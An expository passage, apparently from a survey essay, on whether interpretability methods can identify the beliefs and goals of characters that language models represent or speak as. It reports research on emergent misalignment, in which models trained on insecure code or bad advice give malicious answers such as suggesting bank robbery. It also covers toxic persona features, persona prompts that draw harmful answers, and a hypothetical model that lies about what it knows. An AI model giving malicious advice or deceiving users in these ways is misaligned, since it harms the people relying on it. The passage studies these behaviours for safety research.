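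These experiments used artificial tokens, but *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used ordinary text, written by a language model while its activations were pushed in one of eight directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour on a ring. A small network trained on the text partly learned to track this hidden variable. A linear readout of its activations matched an ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and named the active direction 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, not from having learned how it moves.

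*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's state partway through a story as a probability distribution over a space of emotions. Unlike the "yes" example, this distinguishes a character's mixed feelings, which are a single point in the space, from uncertainty about what she feels, which is probability spread over several points.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from ordinary language models. Dai and colleagues had found in 2025 that pre-trained language models can learn to predict hidden Markov models from a long prompt. Building on this, Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, each a hidden Markov model. Linear readouts recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending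 on the language model and the source. For two of the four families of sources, the activations held more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could account for. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the last ten positions, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new state, while a random belief state had no such effect.

They chose sources with low randomness and distinctive belief states, and they acknowledge that the network might represent some other feature from which the beliefs can be read. They also leave open whether the information beyond the next-token probabilities affects later predictions. In the "yes" example, all three models give the same first answer, so only an effect on the second answer could distinguish them.

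## What has been tested about characters inside language models?

The belief states in those experiments are an ideal observer's, and a character in a story may believe something different. Experiments on characters differ in whether the network speaks as the character. If we give a chat assistant a story about Ruth and ask where she thinks the key is, the network has to represent Ruth, but it answers as the assistant. If we ask the same network to play Ruth, it speaks as her. A correct answer about Ruth doesn't show that her beliefs and goals are producing the words.

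Researchers have applied causal abstraction to characters that a network represents. For the character the network speaks as, they have mostly shifted the network's activations in some direction and measured how the text changes. This tests much less of an agent-level model than causal abstraction does.

### What Carla believes about the cup

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of short stories called CausalToM. In one of them, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other is doing. The network must output what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 95% of these questions right, and 92% when the story also states who can see whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 72% and 31% right. The researchers ran each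 intervention on 80 examples that the network answers correctly, so their account doesn't cover the network's mistakes.

The high-level model they propose has no variable called Belief. It works with numbers that record order of appearance:

1. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
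2. It files each drink's number under the numbers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When a question names Carla and the cup, it finds their numbers and retrieves the drink number filed under that pair.
4. It uses the drink number to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the two retrieval steps lookbacks because at a later word the network retrieves information it stored at an earlier one.

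To test the final retrieval, they used a source story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. They copied the activations at the prompt's last token from this story into the original, one layer at a time. The predicted answer depends on what those activations hold.

| Content of the copied activations | Predicted answer in the original story |
|---|---|
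| The answer itself | tea |
| The position of the right drink | beer |
| The names in the question | coffee |

Copying at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. The network therefore seems to hold the drink's position first and the drink itself only a few layers later. The third row corresponds to the lexical mechanism of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Prakash and colleagues didn't present that mechanism as a competing explanation, but their result counts against it for these stories. With only two characters, however, every position is either first or last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position alone controlled the answer in those two places. A story with ten people might well require the mixture of mechanisms.

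The predicted answer differs from the original in all these swaps, so a patch with no effect would score 0, compared with 0.75 on Ruth's ten prompts.

Replacing activations at earlier words also produced evidence that supports the other steps. When the researchers replaced the activations at the two drink words with those from a story told in reverse order, the network retrieved the wrong drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Replacing the activations at the characters and containers had the same effect at layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers held the drink words' activations fixed. Otherwise the replacement changes both where the network stores a drink and where it looks for that drink when answering the question. The two still match, so the high-level model predicts the original answer, which a researcher could not have predicted from knowing only that these layers matter.

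The alignment map came in two versions. One copies a token's whole activation vector. The other finds the main directions in which activations vary across 500 samples, then learns which of them to copy to maximize the probability of the answer the high-level model predicts. Because it can select only from these directions, it has less freedom than distributed alignment search to create an apparent variable. Both versions gave the same result for the final retrieval.

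When Bob can see Carla in the story, the network has to attribute her knowledge to him too. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. They copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which he can't, and checked whether the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying at the sentence about who sees whom worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying at the question and answer words worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying at both places worked, as expected if the network has to match a pointer in one place with an address in the other. The researchers could not determine what this lookback retrieves, but their best guess is the number of the observed character.

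It is less clear that the model describes beliefs. Nobody in these stories changes what is in a container after someone has filled it, so every belief a character has about a container is true. We could instead say that the variables record what each person put into a container or saw go into it. As with Ruth's two goals, no swap between these stories could provide evidence for one description over the other.

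Stories with false beliefs could help, and Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, an earlier set of stories that includes them. Copying the position at the last token redirected the answer at layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as before. Swapping activations between true-belief and false-belief stories also switched the answer to the other possible state of the object. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM doesn't allow all the matched changes they need. They also found that the directions holding the position differ between the two sets of stories. So the high-level model passes on both sets, but with a separate alignment map for each, and we would need a further reason to treat these as one belief variable.

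The same kinds of swap gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although Prakash and colleagues swapped only whole activation vectors in those models. This is reasonable evidence that language models can have something like Ruth's Belief variable when they answer questions about her. It isn't evidence about Goal or Action, because Bob and Carla have no goals in the high-level model and make no choices. The researchers also tested the steps of only one algorithm, and didn't check whether a different complete algorithm would pass the same swaps, as different algorithms did in the XOR networks.

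### Traits and the Assistant

Work on the character a network speaks as often starts with a single trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. It needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, researchers obtain one group of responses that show the trait and another group that don't, and subtract the average activations:

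v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

Adding αv to the activations while the network generates text strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations extend along v.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises results showing that vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination each caused the matching behaviour. Both prompts and training data shifted networks along these vectors. The vector for evil could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

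The high-level model in such a test has one inner variable, the strength of the trait, and predicts only that a stronger trait leads to more of the behaviour. It doesn't represent what the character believes or wants. A blackmailer and a conspiracy theorist might both score high on evil and still make different choices in most situations.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. The main direction of variation among these averages ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default chat persona, the Assistant, was near the reviewer and consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles.

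Pushing activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to give up the Assistant's identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model developed in China. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Prompts that assign a harmful persona drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without any push, and pushing towards the Assistant reduced that rate. In two base models, pushing towards the Assistant made them more likely to write as a therapist, consultant or other helpful person, so at least part of the axis predates training as an assistant.

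Lu and colleagues also kept activations from drifting too far from the Assistant, using a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along the axis, and τ is the minimum allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If h extends only to 3, it falls 2 short of the minimum, so the rule adds 2v. If h already extends beyond 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, applying the rule at several layers cut harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

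A model's position on the axis does not show which character it is playing. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave harmful answers more often. In one conversation, capping led Qwen to refuse the user's requests or suggest ethical alternatives, though it still took on the role of an information broker involved in insider trading.

The position on the axis also depended mostly on the user's latest message. Features of that message predicted the position of the reply fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but not how far it had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). We expect a character's beliefs to carry over from one message to the next, so the position seems to reflect the current request more than the character's earlier experiences.

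The map is not entirely unique either. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis about as effective for their interventions as the main direction of variation among the roles. The similarity they report at the middle layer shows only that the two directions are less than about 45 degrees apart.

They doubt that a linear direction can capture the whole Assistant, and suspect that some of it is in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. An interchange intervention could not copy that part from one run to another.

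### Persona features after harmful training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

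To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They shifted the original GPT-4o's activations along each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers on 44 test prompts, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

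Wang and colleagues' measurements count against the simplest high-level model of this result, which has one variable for the active persona that harmful training switches from helpful to toxic. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the misaligned models. A combination of features might fit better, but the researchers did not test a rule for how the features combine, and they suggest that this may require studying circuits.

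Several of the ten features involve sarcasm, and a sarcastic adviser can use the same words as a malicious one while having a different goal. Suppose the network tells a user never to see a doctor. Both advisers would know this is bad advice, but the malicious one would want the user to follow it, while the sarcastic one would expect her to get the joke. If she replied that she had cancelled her appointment, the malicious adviser would approve and the sarcastic one would probably correct her. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. This suggests that sarcasm played a larger part in those models, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate a goal and swap it between prompts where the two advisers would act differently.

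Later work makes it less likely that the features are specific to GPT-4o or to the method. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. This comparison is needed because pushing a network hard in almost any direction could change its behaviour.

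The toxic persona feature becomes active when the network reads a villain's words, and it can also make the network produce such words. A researcher who sees only that the feature is active therefore can't tell whether the network is representing a villain or speaking as one.

### Rival accounts of who is speaking

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a general account of these results called the persona selection model. In this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. We can then largely predict how an AI assistant behaves from the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals. They acknowledge that the idea is not new and builds on the simulator view.

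One of the better pieces of evidence for the persona selection model comes from changing the training prompts. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the network broadly malicious. The persona selection model predicts this, because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest bad intentions. If insecure code were harmful training material whatever the context, changing the prompts would make no difference.

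They also caution that features that survive from the first training may be easier to interpret than features a network learns later. Researchers who look inside networks may therefore be finding familiar characters partly because those are the ones their methods can detect.

In this account, some agent-level model of the Assistant fits the network, but the model's variables are left unspecified. Marks and colleagues consider several alternatives. The network might have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant. A simple mechanism might choose between personas and so pursue an aim that none of them has. Or another persona might be playing the Assistant.

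A coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference belongs to the network itself or to the Assistant character. In text written as the user's side of a conversation, heads leads to a probability puzzle and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued this text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant prefers the puzzle, but the text was supposed to be the user's. The network itself may have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence that the trained network is no longer a pure predictor, but they don't use it to choose between these explanations.

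They also describe a case in which two different characters could explain the same behavior. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know.

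An interchange intervention could separate these explanations. We would copy the activations that cause the denial from a run on the Olympics question into runs on other questions, which the network normally answers as Alice. There are three cases to compare, because Alice might be hiding one topic or playing dumb in general.

| Question in the base run | Alice hides only the Olympics | Alice plays dumb in general | The network switches to Bob |
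|---|---|---|---|
| An event in 2018 | answers | denies knowing | answers |
| An event in 2023 | answers | denies knowing | denies knowing |

The two questions together distinguish all three, but the test depends on finding activations that encode the reason for the denial without encoding the topic of the question. Marks and colleagues offer the case as a thought experiment and don't test it on a network.

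*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. Harmful training might shift the Assistant towards harmful characters while leaving the network's other personas intact, or it might damage the network's ability to keep personas distinct and stable. As future work, the paper proposes training a network on harmful data while preserving the answers its base model gives to questionnaires as various personas. If the Assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, the shift could happen without the damage. Even a clear result would concern how the network maintains its personas, not what any of them believes or wants.

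None of these studies compares two complete agent-level models of the same character on one network. They therefore don't test whether the network stores a belief and a goal separately for a character it speaks as, or whether the two combine to determine what the character does. Researchers could begin with a version of the restaurant story in which the network plays Carla and must choose a container. If Carla wants coffee, swapping in the belief that the coffee is in the bottle should make her reach for the bottle. If she wants beer, the same swap should have a different effect, which researchers would have to predict from each rival model before the test.

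## Which further requirements could narrow the field to one model?

Two rival models of Carla could both pass such an experiment, so researchers would need another reason to prefer one. The better model might predict behaviour on new inputs, be simpler, or leave less of the network unexplained. Each of these requirements excludes some rivals, but even together they don't resolve all the conflicts described so far.

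### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues tolerate recoded models, which suits explanations of one precisely defined behaviour. But researchers usually see a small sample of what a network does, and a task such as predicting what Ruth will do has no exact boundary. For such tasks, Geiger and colleagues want an explanation that also holds in untested cases.

A variable can fail this requirement and still work on all the inputs used to find it. Suppose we run distributed alignment search for Ruth's belief using only prompts about a drawer and a box. It might find the direction that separates the word "drawer" from the word "box". Every swap between those prompts would succeed, but copying the same direction between prompts about a tin and a jar would change nothing. Geiger and colleagues warn that this kind of overfitting becomes more likely as search methods become more powerful.

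A failed prediction may narrow what a model's variable represents rather than refute the model. If the child who can match shapes with faces could not match shapes with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's inner variable represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain. Ruth's Belief could likewise turn out to represent only which of two words applies, rather than where things are.

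The best evidence that causal variables help with new inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the network has formed the key variables of a known mechanism on the given input. The other reads the values of those variables and predicts from them. Both worked well on familiar inputs, and on unfamiliar ones they beat methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role. In one task, for example, the network judges whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

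This supports the idea that mechanisms predict new cases better than correlations do. But Huang and colleagues compared causal features with other features, not two causal models that had both passed, so their result doesn't show how often prediction would decide between such models.

Predicting behavior on new inputs can't settle every conflict between models. The XOR networks have only four possible inputs, and both algorithms passed on all of them, so no new inputs remain. The characters A and B, whose odds and thresholds differ by the same factor, choose the same action on every input, including new ones.

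### Simplicity of the map and the model

A high-level model can look simple because the complexity is in the alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, if a network meets a few mild conditions, then for any algorithm that solves its task, some alignment map makes the algorithm pass the test for causal abstraction. In Geiger and colleagues' summary of the conditions, the network must solve the task, have room for the algorithm and lose almost no information from one layer to the next.

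The paper's experiments compare identity maps, which leave the neurons as they are; linear maps, which include the rotations of distributed alignment search; and non-linear maps of adjustable complexity. As the maps became more complex, they fitted algorithms even to networks that do not solve the task. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Geiger and colleagues note that the experimenters often found it very hard to learn one.

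Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights can reveal a map that is too powerful. If the search reaches an IIA of 0.91 on the trained network and 0.88 on the random copy, which can't distinguish a drawer from a box, the map accounts for most of the score. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the map in advance, so that each high-level variable is one of the activations the explanation keeps. This map can't overfit, but it would miss a belief spread over many neurons.

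Most researchers choose linear maps as a compromise. Requiring a linear map would rule out the recoding between the two circuits, and a later layer can easily use information stored along a direction. But linearity is an assumption about networks, and it is sometimes wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. In 2025, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pre-trained language model. They also expect that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

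Simplicity of the high-level model matters too, because without it the most accurate explanation is the network itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes this point in a footnote, suggesting that a highly complex abstraction would serve little purpose when the network is already a causal model.

Description length is one way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. We count the bits needed to write down the high-level model, the map and a list of the swaps that the model gets wrong:

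total = bits(model) + bits(map) + bits(errors).

The explanation that takes the smallest total number of bits is preferred. If a model fails on a fraction ε of n swaps, listing the failures takes about n × h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

Suppose one model of Ruth has an IIA of 0.91 and a second has an IIA of 0.95, but the second model and its map take 200 more bits to write down. Encoding the errors takes 0.436 bits per swap for the first model and 0.286 for the second, a saving of 0.15 bits. Over 1,000 swaps the second model saves 150 bits, so the first still has the smaller total, but over 2,000 swaps the second saves 300 bits and its total is smaller.

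The network did not change between those two verdicts. In ordinary statistics, more data rightly justifies a more complex model, but here the researcher can produce as many swaps as she likes, and with enough of them any gain in accuracy outweighs any amount of complexity. The bit count also depends on the language we write the models in. Agent-level models take few bits in a language with a built-in word for "belief". Researchers therefore have no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and the right weighting may depend on whether they want to control the network or to describe what is in it.

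Even an agreed rate would leave several ties. Each of the two XOR algorithms has two inner variables and one final gate. The key-seeking and sister-pleasing models of Ruth are about the same length, as are A and B. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that simplicity favours contrived accounts of an agent's goals, which is a further reason not to rely on simplicity alone.

### The rest of the network

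An interchange intervention leaves in place the activations that the map assigns to no variable. These can still affect the output, so passing the test doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes necessary components from sufficient ones. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which researchers test by copying its activations into a run that lacks the relevant information. Two redundant copies of Ruth's belief could each be sufficient without either being necessary.

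Researchers who study circuits therefore also ask for completeness, meaning that the explanation includes every part the network uses for the task, and minimality, meaning that it includes nothing else. We can test completeness with a swap. In the base prompt, Ruth is sure the key is in the drawer, and in the source prompt, she is sure it is in the box. We leave Belief and Goal alone and replace everything else in the layer with activations from the source. If the model is complete at that layer, the next word is still "drawer". If it changes to "box", some of the information about the key was outside the explanation.

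Completeness also narrows the field when two models of Ruth put their variables in separate neurons of the same layer, because at most one of them can be complete. Suppose we copy the values of all the first model's neurons from the box prompt into the drawer run. The first model then predicts "box", while the second predicts "drawer" if nothing outside its own neurons matters, because those neurons haven't changed. The network's answer shows which model to reject.

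Competing models can still pass this test if they share neurons or describe different layers. The test doesn't apply directly to the XOR example, because the hidden layer has three units, too few for four separate variables. Completeness mainly narrows down where an algorithm is located, not which algorithm it is. It can't distinguish A from B, which use exactly the same activations.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that an observed effect may reflect the intervention itself rather than the network's normal operation. Replacing most of a layer is a drastic change, so the source prompt should differ from the base prompt as little as possible.

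### Comparing whole networks and discovering variables

Two recent methods are meant to work without a hand-written candidate. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

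A score called congruity measures how far two networks share an interpretation. To calculate it, researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They take two variants of one network and one of the other, and check whether the two from the same network have activations more similar to each other's than to the third's. They repeat this many times, swapping the networks' roles. If the networks share an interpretation, the variants from the same network should be closer only about half the time, giving a congruity near 1. If they are always closer, congruity is 0.

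The researchers first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They used six designs, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same design, averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

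The method could help us decide whether a small model tracks Ruth's belief in the same way as a large one, but it is less useful for choosing between two accounts of one network. Sun and Toneva made their language model variants by altering components outside a circuit that other researchers had already identified, so any doubt about whether that circuit is the only one also applies to the method. Their principle also depends on a fixed class of maps. If the class allows us to halve a number, every network that implements A also implements B, and the principle treats A and B as one interpretation. This removes the conflict by definition but doesn't show whether the character thinks the claim is likely.

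Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level variables directly from the activations. They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors, and learn which neurons feed each factor and which neurons it affects. In general, many sets of factors would fit, so they require every factor to have a neuron that feeds only that factor and a neuron that only that factor affects. They prove that, given the correct graph of influences between neurons, this leaves a single set of connections, apart from the order of the factors.

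Of these proposals, this one comes closest to guaranteeing a unique answer, and it doesn't require Belief and Goal to use entirely separate neurons. But it guarantees only the connections, because any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values leaves the neurons' behaviour unchanged. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, the only changes still allowed are rescaling it and shifting it by a constant, and halving A's odds to get B's is a rescaling.

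In artificial systems with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones where the theory allowed a perfect match. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to tell whether a number is divisible by 6, and used the method to extract three factors. On a measure that allows for non-linear relations, the factors scored 0.72 for matching expected concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 for matching irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The match was good for divisibility by 2 but weak for divisibility by 3, at 0.32. The networks may have used another strategy, or the method may have missed the factor. The method requires knowing the number of factors in advance, and Saulus and colleagues have yet to test whether changing a discovered factor changes the network's behaviour as expected.

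### Statistical certainty and stated assumptions

A comparison between rival models also depends on how many swaps the researcher runs and how she chooses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes IIA as one case of a general score built from a distribution of interventions, a class of candidate explanations and a measure of disagreement. Changing the distribution can change which explanations count as equivalent, so the paper recommends that researchers state which one they use.

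*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) builds a statistical procedure on the same idea. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions her claim covers, then draws tests from them and reports a range for the true score. For n independent tests, the simplest 95% range extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) on either side of the measured score. If the 100 swaps of Ruth's belief had been independent draws from a large population of prompts, an IIA of 0.91 would have a margin of 0.14, so the range would start at 0.77, barely above the 0.75 that an idle patch can reach. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 4,600 swaps.

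That formula holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people watch the score and stop when it looks convincing, so Asiaee uses ranges that stay valid no matter how often the researcher checks the score. He also compares competing models on the same swaps, which makes small differences easier to detect. When a researcher has picked the best of many candidates, he widens the ranges.

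In one experiment, Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The best version scored 0.99 when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, and 0.69 when the chance was one in two. In another, he tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads for the task about John and Mary. Copying any circuit's activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, and about 100 to 120 tests were enough to establish this. The procedure can therefore make us confident about each of the five circuits without choosing between them. Asiaee acknowledges this, distinguishing between estimating a score, which his method does, and determining whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. A and B would have exactly the same IIA after any number of swaps.

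An assumption usually settles that second question. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims about networks should state their assumptions. Under this proposal, a paper would say in its abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. For distributed alignment search, the list would include the assumption that gradient descent has found a genuine alignment and not a statistical artefact. For a claim about Ruth's beliefs, the list would also need the assumption that she values each outcome the same whether or not the key is in the drawer.

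Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report finding none among 30 papers, but this adds little because the people classifying those papers read only abstracts and basic details. Stating these assumptions does not by itself rule out any rival model, but it lets readers see which assumption rules rivals out.

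### A test protocol for an agent-level model

The following steps combine these proposals with the failures described earlier. They are a synthesis and not an established standard.

1. Before running any swap, write down at least two complete agent-level models and what each predicts. This guards against reporting the one model that somebody happened to test, when a rival would have passed as well, as happened with XOR. It also prevents researchers from drawing the boundaries of a combined model after seeing the results.

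2. Choose prompts on which the rivals disagree, such as the one in which Ruth's sister wants the torch, and swap the disputed variable between them. Report separately the swaps that should change the answer. An idle patch scores zero on those, so it can't produce the impressive averages and perfect buckets that it could elsewhere.

3. Find the belief variable using one kind of decision, then test it on others. If the variable that controls which container Ruth opens is her belief, copying it should also change what she tells her sister and where she sends a friend to look. A variable that holds only the next action should leave those answers as they were. As with the bet at even stakes, this step makes B harder to defend but can't rule it out.

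4. Fix the class of maps, the layers to search and the number of directions in advance. Run the same search on a random copy of the network, and replace the rest of the layer to see whether the answer stays the same. These checks guard against maps that create the variable they were meant to find, against elaborate recodings and against a second copy of the belief outside the explanation.

5. Freeze the map and test all the rivals on prompts that played no part in finding it. Include new objects, new wording and stories in which Ruth is mistaken, and report a range for the difference between the rivals' scores. Held-out prompts expose a variable that matched the belief only by coincidence, as in the two-input puzzle, and a model that holds only on the prompts someone selected for it.

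The study of Carla's cup by Prakash and colleagues already meets part of this protocol. It restricted the class of maps and used swaps that distinguished between the possible contents of the activations. The third step doesn't yet apply, because the study's high-level model has no goals or choices. The study falls short of the fifth step, because the second set of stories needed a new map.

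## Do several valid models mean there is no one character?

We could follow every step of that protocol and still be unable to choose between models A and B, whose odds and thresholds differ by a factor of two. When Ruth is 60% sure of a claim under model A, she is 43% sure of it under model B, yet both models predict the same result for every swap. If the claim is that the key is in the drawer, we can't say whether Ruth thinks it is probably there. A sceptic might conclude that no particular Ruth exists in the network.

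### The argument

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A character exists in the computation if and only if an agent-level model of it is a causal abstraction of the network.
2. Two agent-level models with different beliefs or goals can both be causal abstractions of one network.
3. No further fact favours one of them.
4. So there is no fact about which character exists.

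Premise 2 is hard to deny, because whenever a model like A passes, its halved version B passes too.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. By premise 1, a passing model is enough for its character to exist, so if A and B both pass, both characters exist. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic has to add that A and B describe the same woman, who can't think both that the key is probably in the drawer and that it probably isn't. With that addition, premises 1 and 2 contradict each other, and premise 1 has to change.

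According to Premise 1, a character exists *if* a model of it passes, and *only if* one does. Two passing models seem to require two incompatible Ruths, so non-uniqueness threatens the "if", but it doesn't affect the "only if". When every agent-level model of Ruth fails on a network, she isn't in that computation, even if several models might pass on another network. Negative results are therefore still evidence that a character is absent, unless the alignment map is so flexible that no model could fail. Geiger and colleagues are also more confident of the "only if" when they discuss algorithms. They adopt it as a principle, "no computation without abstraction", but say only that they are inclined to accept the "if".

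Premise 3 needs more support than a list of inconclusive tests. Two suspects can fit all the clues in a case although only one of them did it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine the answer even though there is one. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes either answer right. The tie between A and B shows that facts about swaps don't decide between them. It amounts to indeterminacy only if no other kind of fact bears on what a character believes.

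There are four main ways to respond.

| Position | What it does with the argument | How sure is Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| A further fact selects one model | Rejects premise 3 and adds a condition to the "if" | 60% or 43%, but not both |
| Every passing model is realised | Keeps premise 1 and denies that A and B describe one woman | One Ruth is 60% sure and another is 43% sure |
| The network only plays her | Rejects the "if" | No one is there to be sure |
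| There is a real pattern, open to rival interpretations | Accepts premise 3 and denies that this makes her unreal | No fact beyond the best interpretations |

### A fact that selects one model

What a state represents may depend on more than its effects. If training shaped the activations that A maps to 60% because they matched how often the claim was true, that history would favour A, and no swap could have revealed it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what makes a state represent something and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. Teleosemantic theories appeal to the function a state has acquired through selection or learning, so they could treat the training history as decisive.

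However, this history is about the network's own estimate, which Ruth may not share. We could settle her estimate by stating in the prompt that she is 60% sure. But then the deciding fact would be in the text, and the criterion was meant for finding her in the computation as well.

General conditions on representation may not decide between models either. Geiger and colleagues list three: the state must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. In their example of the two circuits that translate into each other, a variable from the first circuit meets all three conditions in a device wired like the second, even though setting it there means rewiring part of the device. Such conditions rule out labels for information the system doesn't use, but two competing models can still both meet them.

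A realist can reply that we haven't yet found the right condition, just as people believed in temperature before they could measure it well. But a realist about Ruth's confidence still has to give some idea of what kind of fact would settle the question, and it would have to be a fact about her.

### One character for each model

Taken literally, the criterion implies that both women are in the network. This is less strange for a network than for a person, since one network already produces the words of many characters. Beckmann and Butlin (2026, *Where is the Mind?*) think we should be open to the possibility that language models host several minds, and even several kinds of mind.

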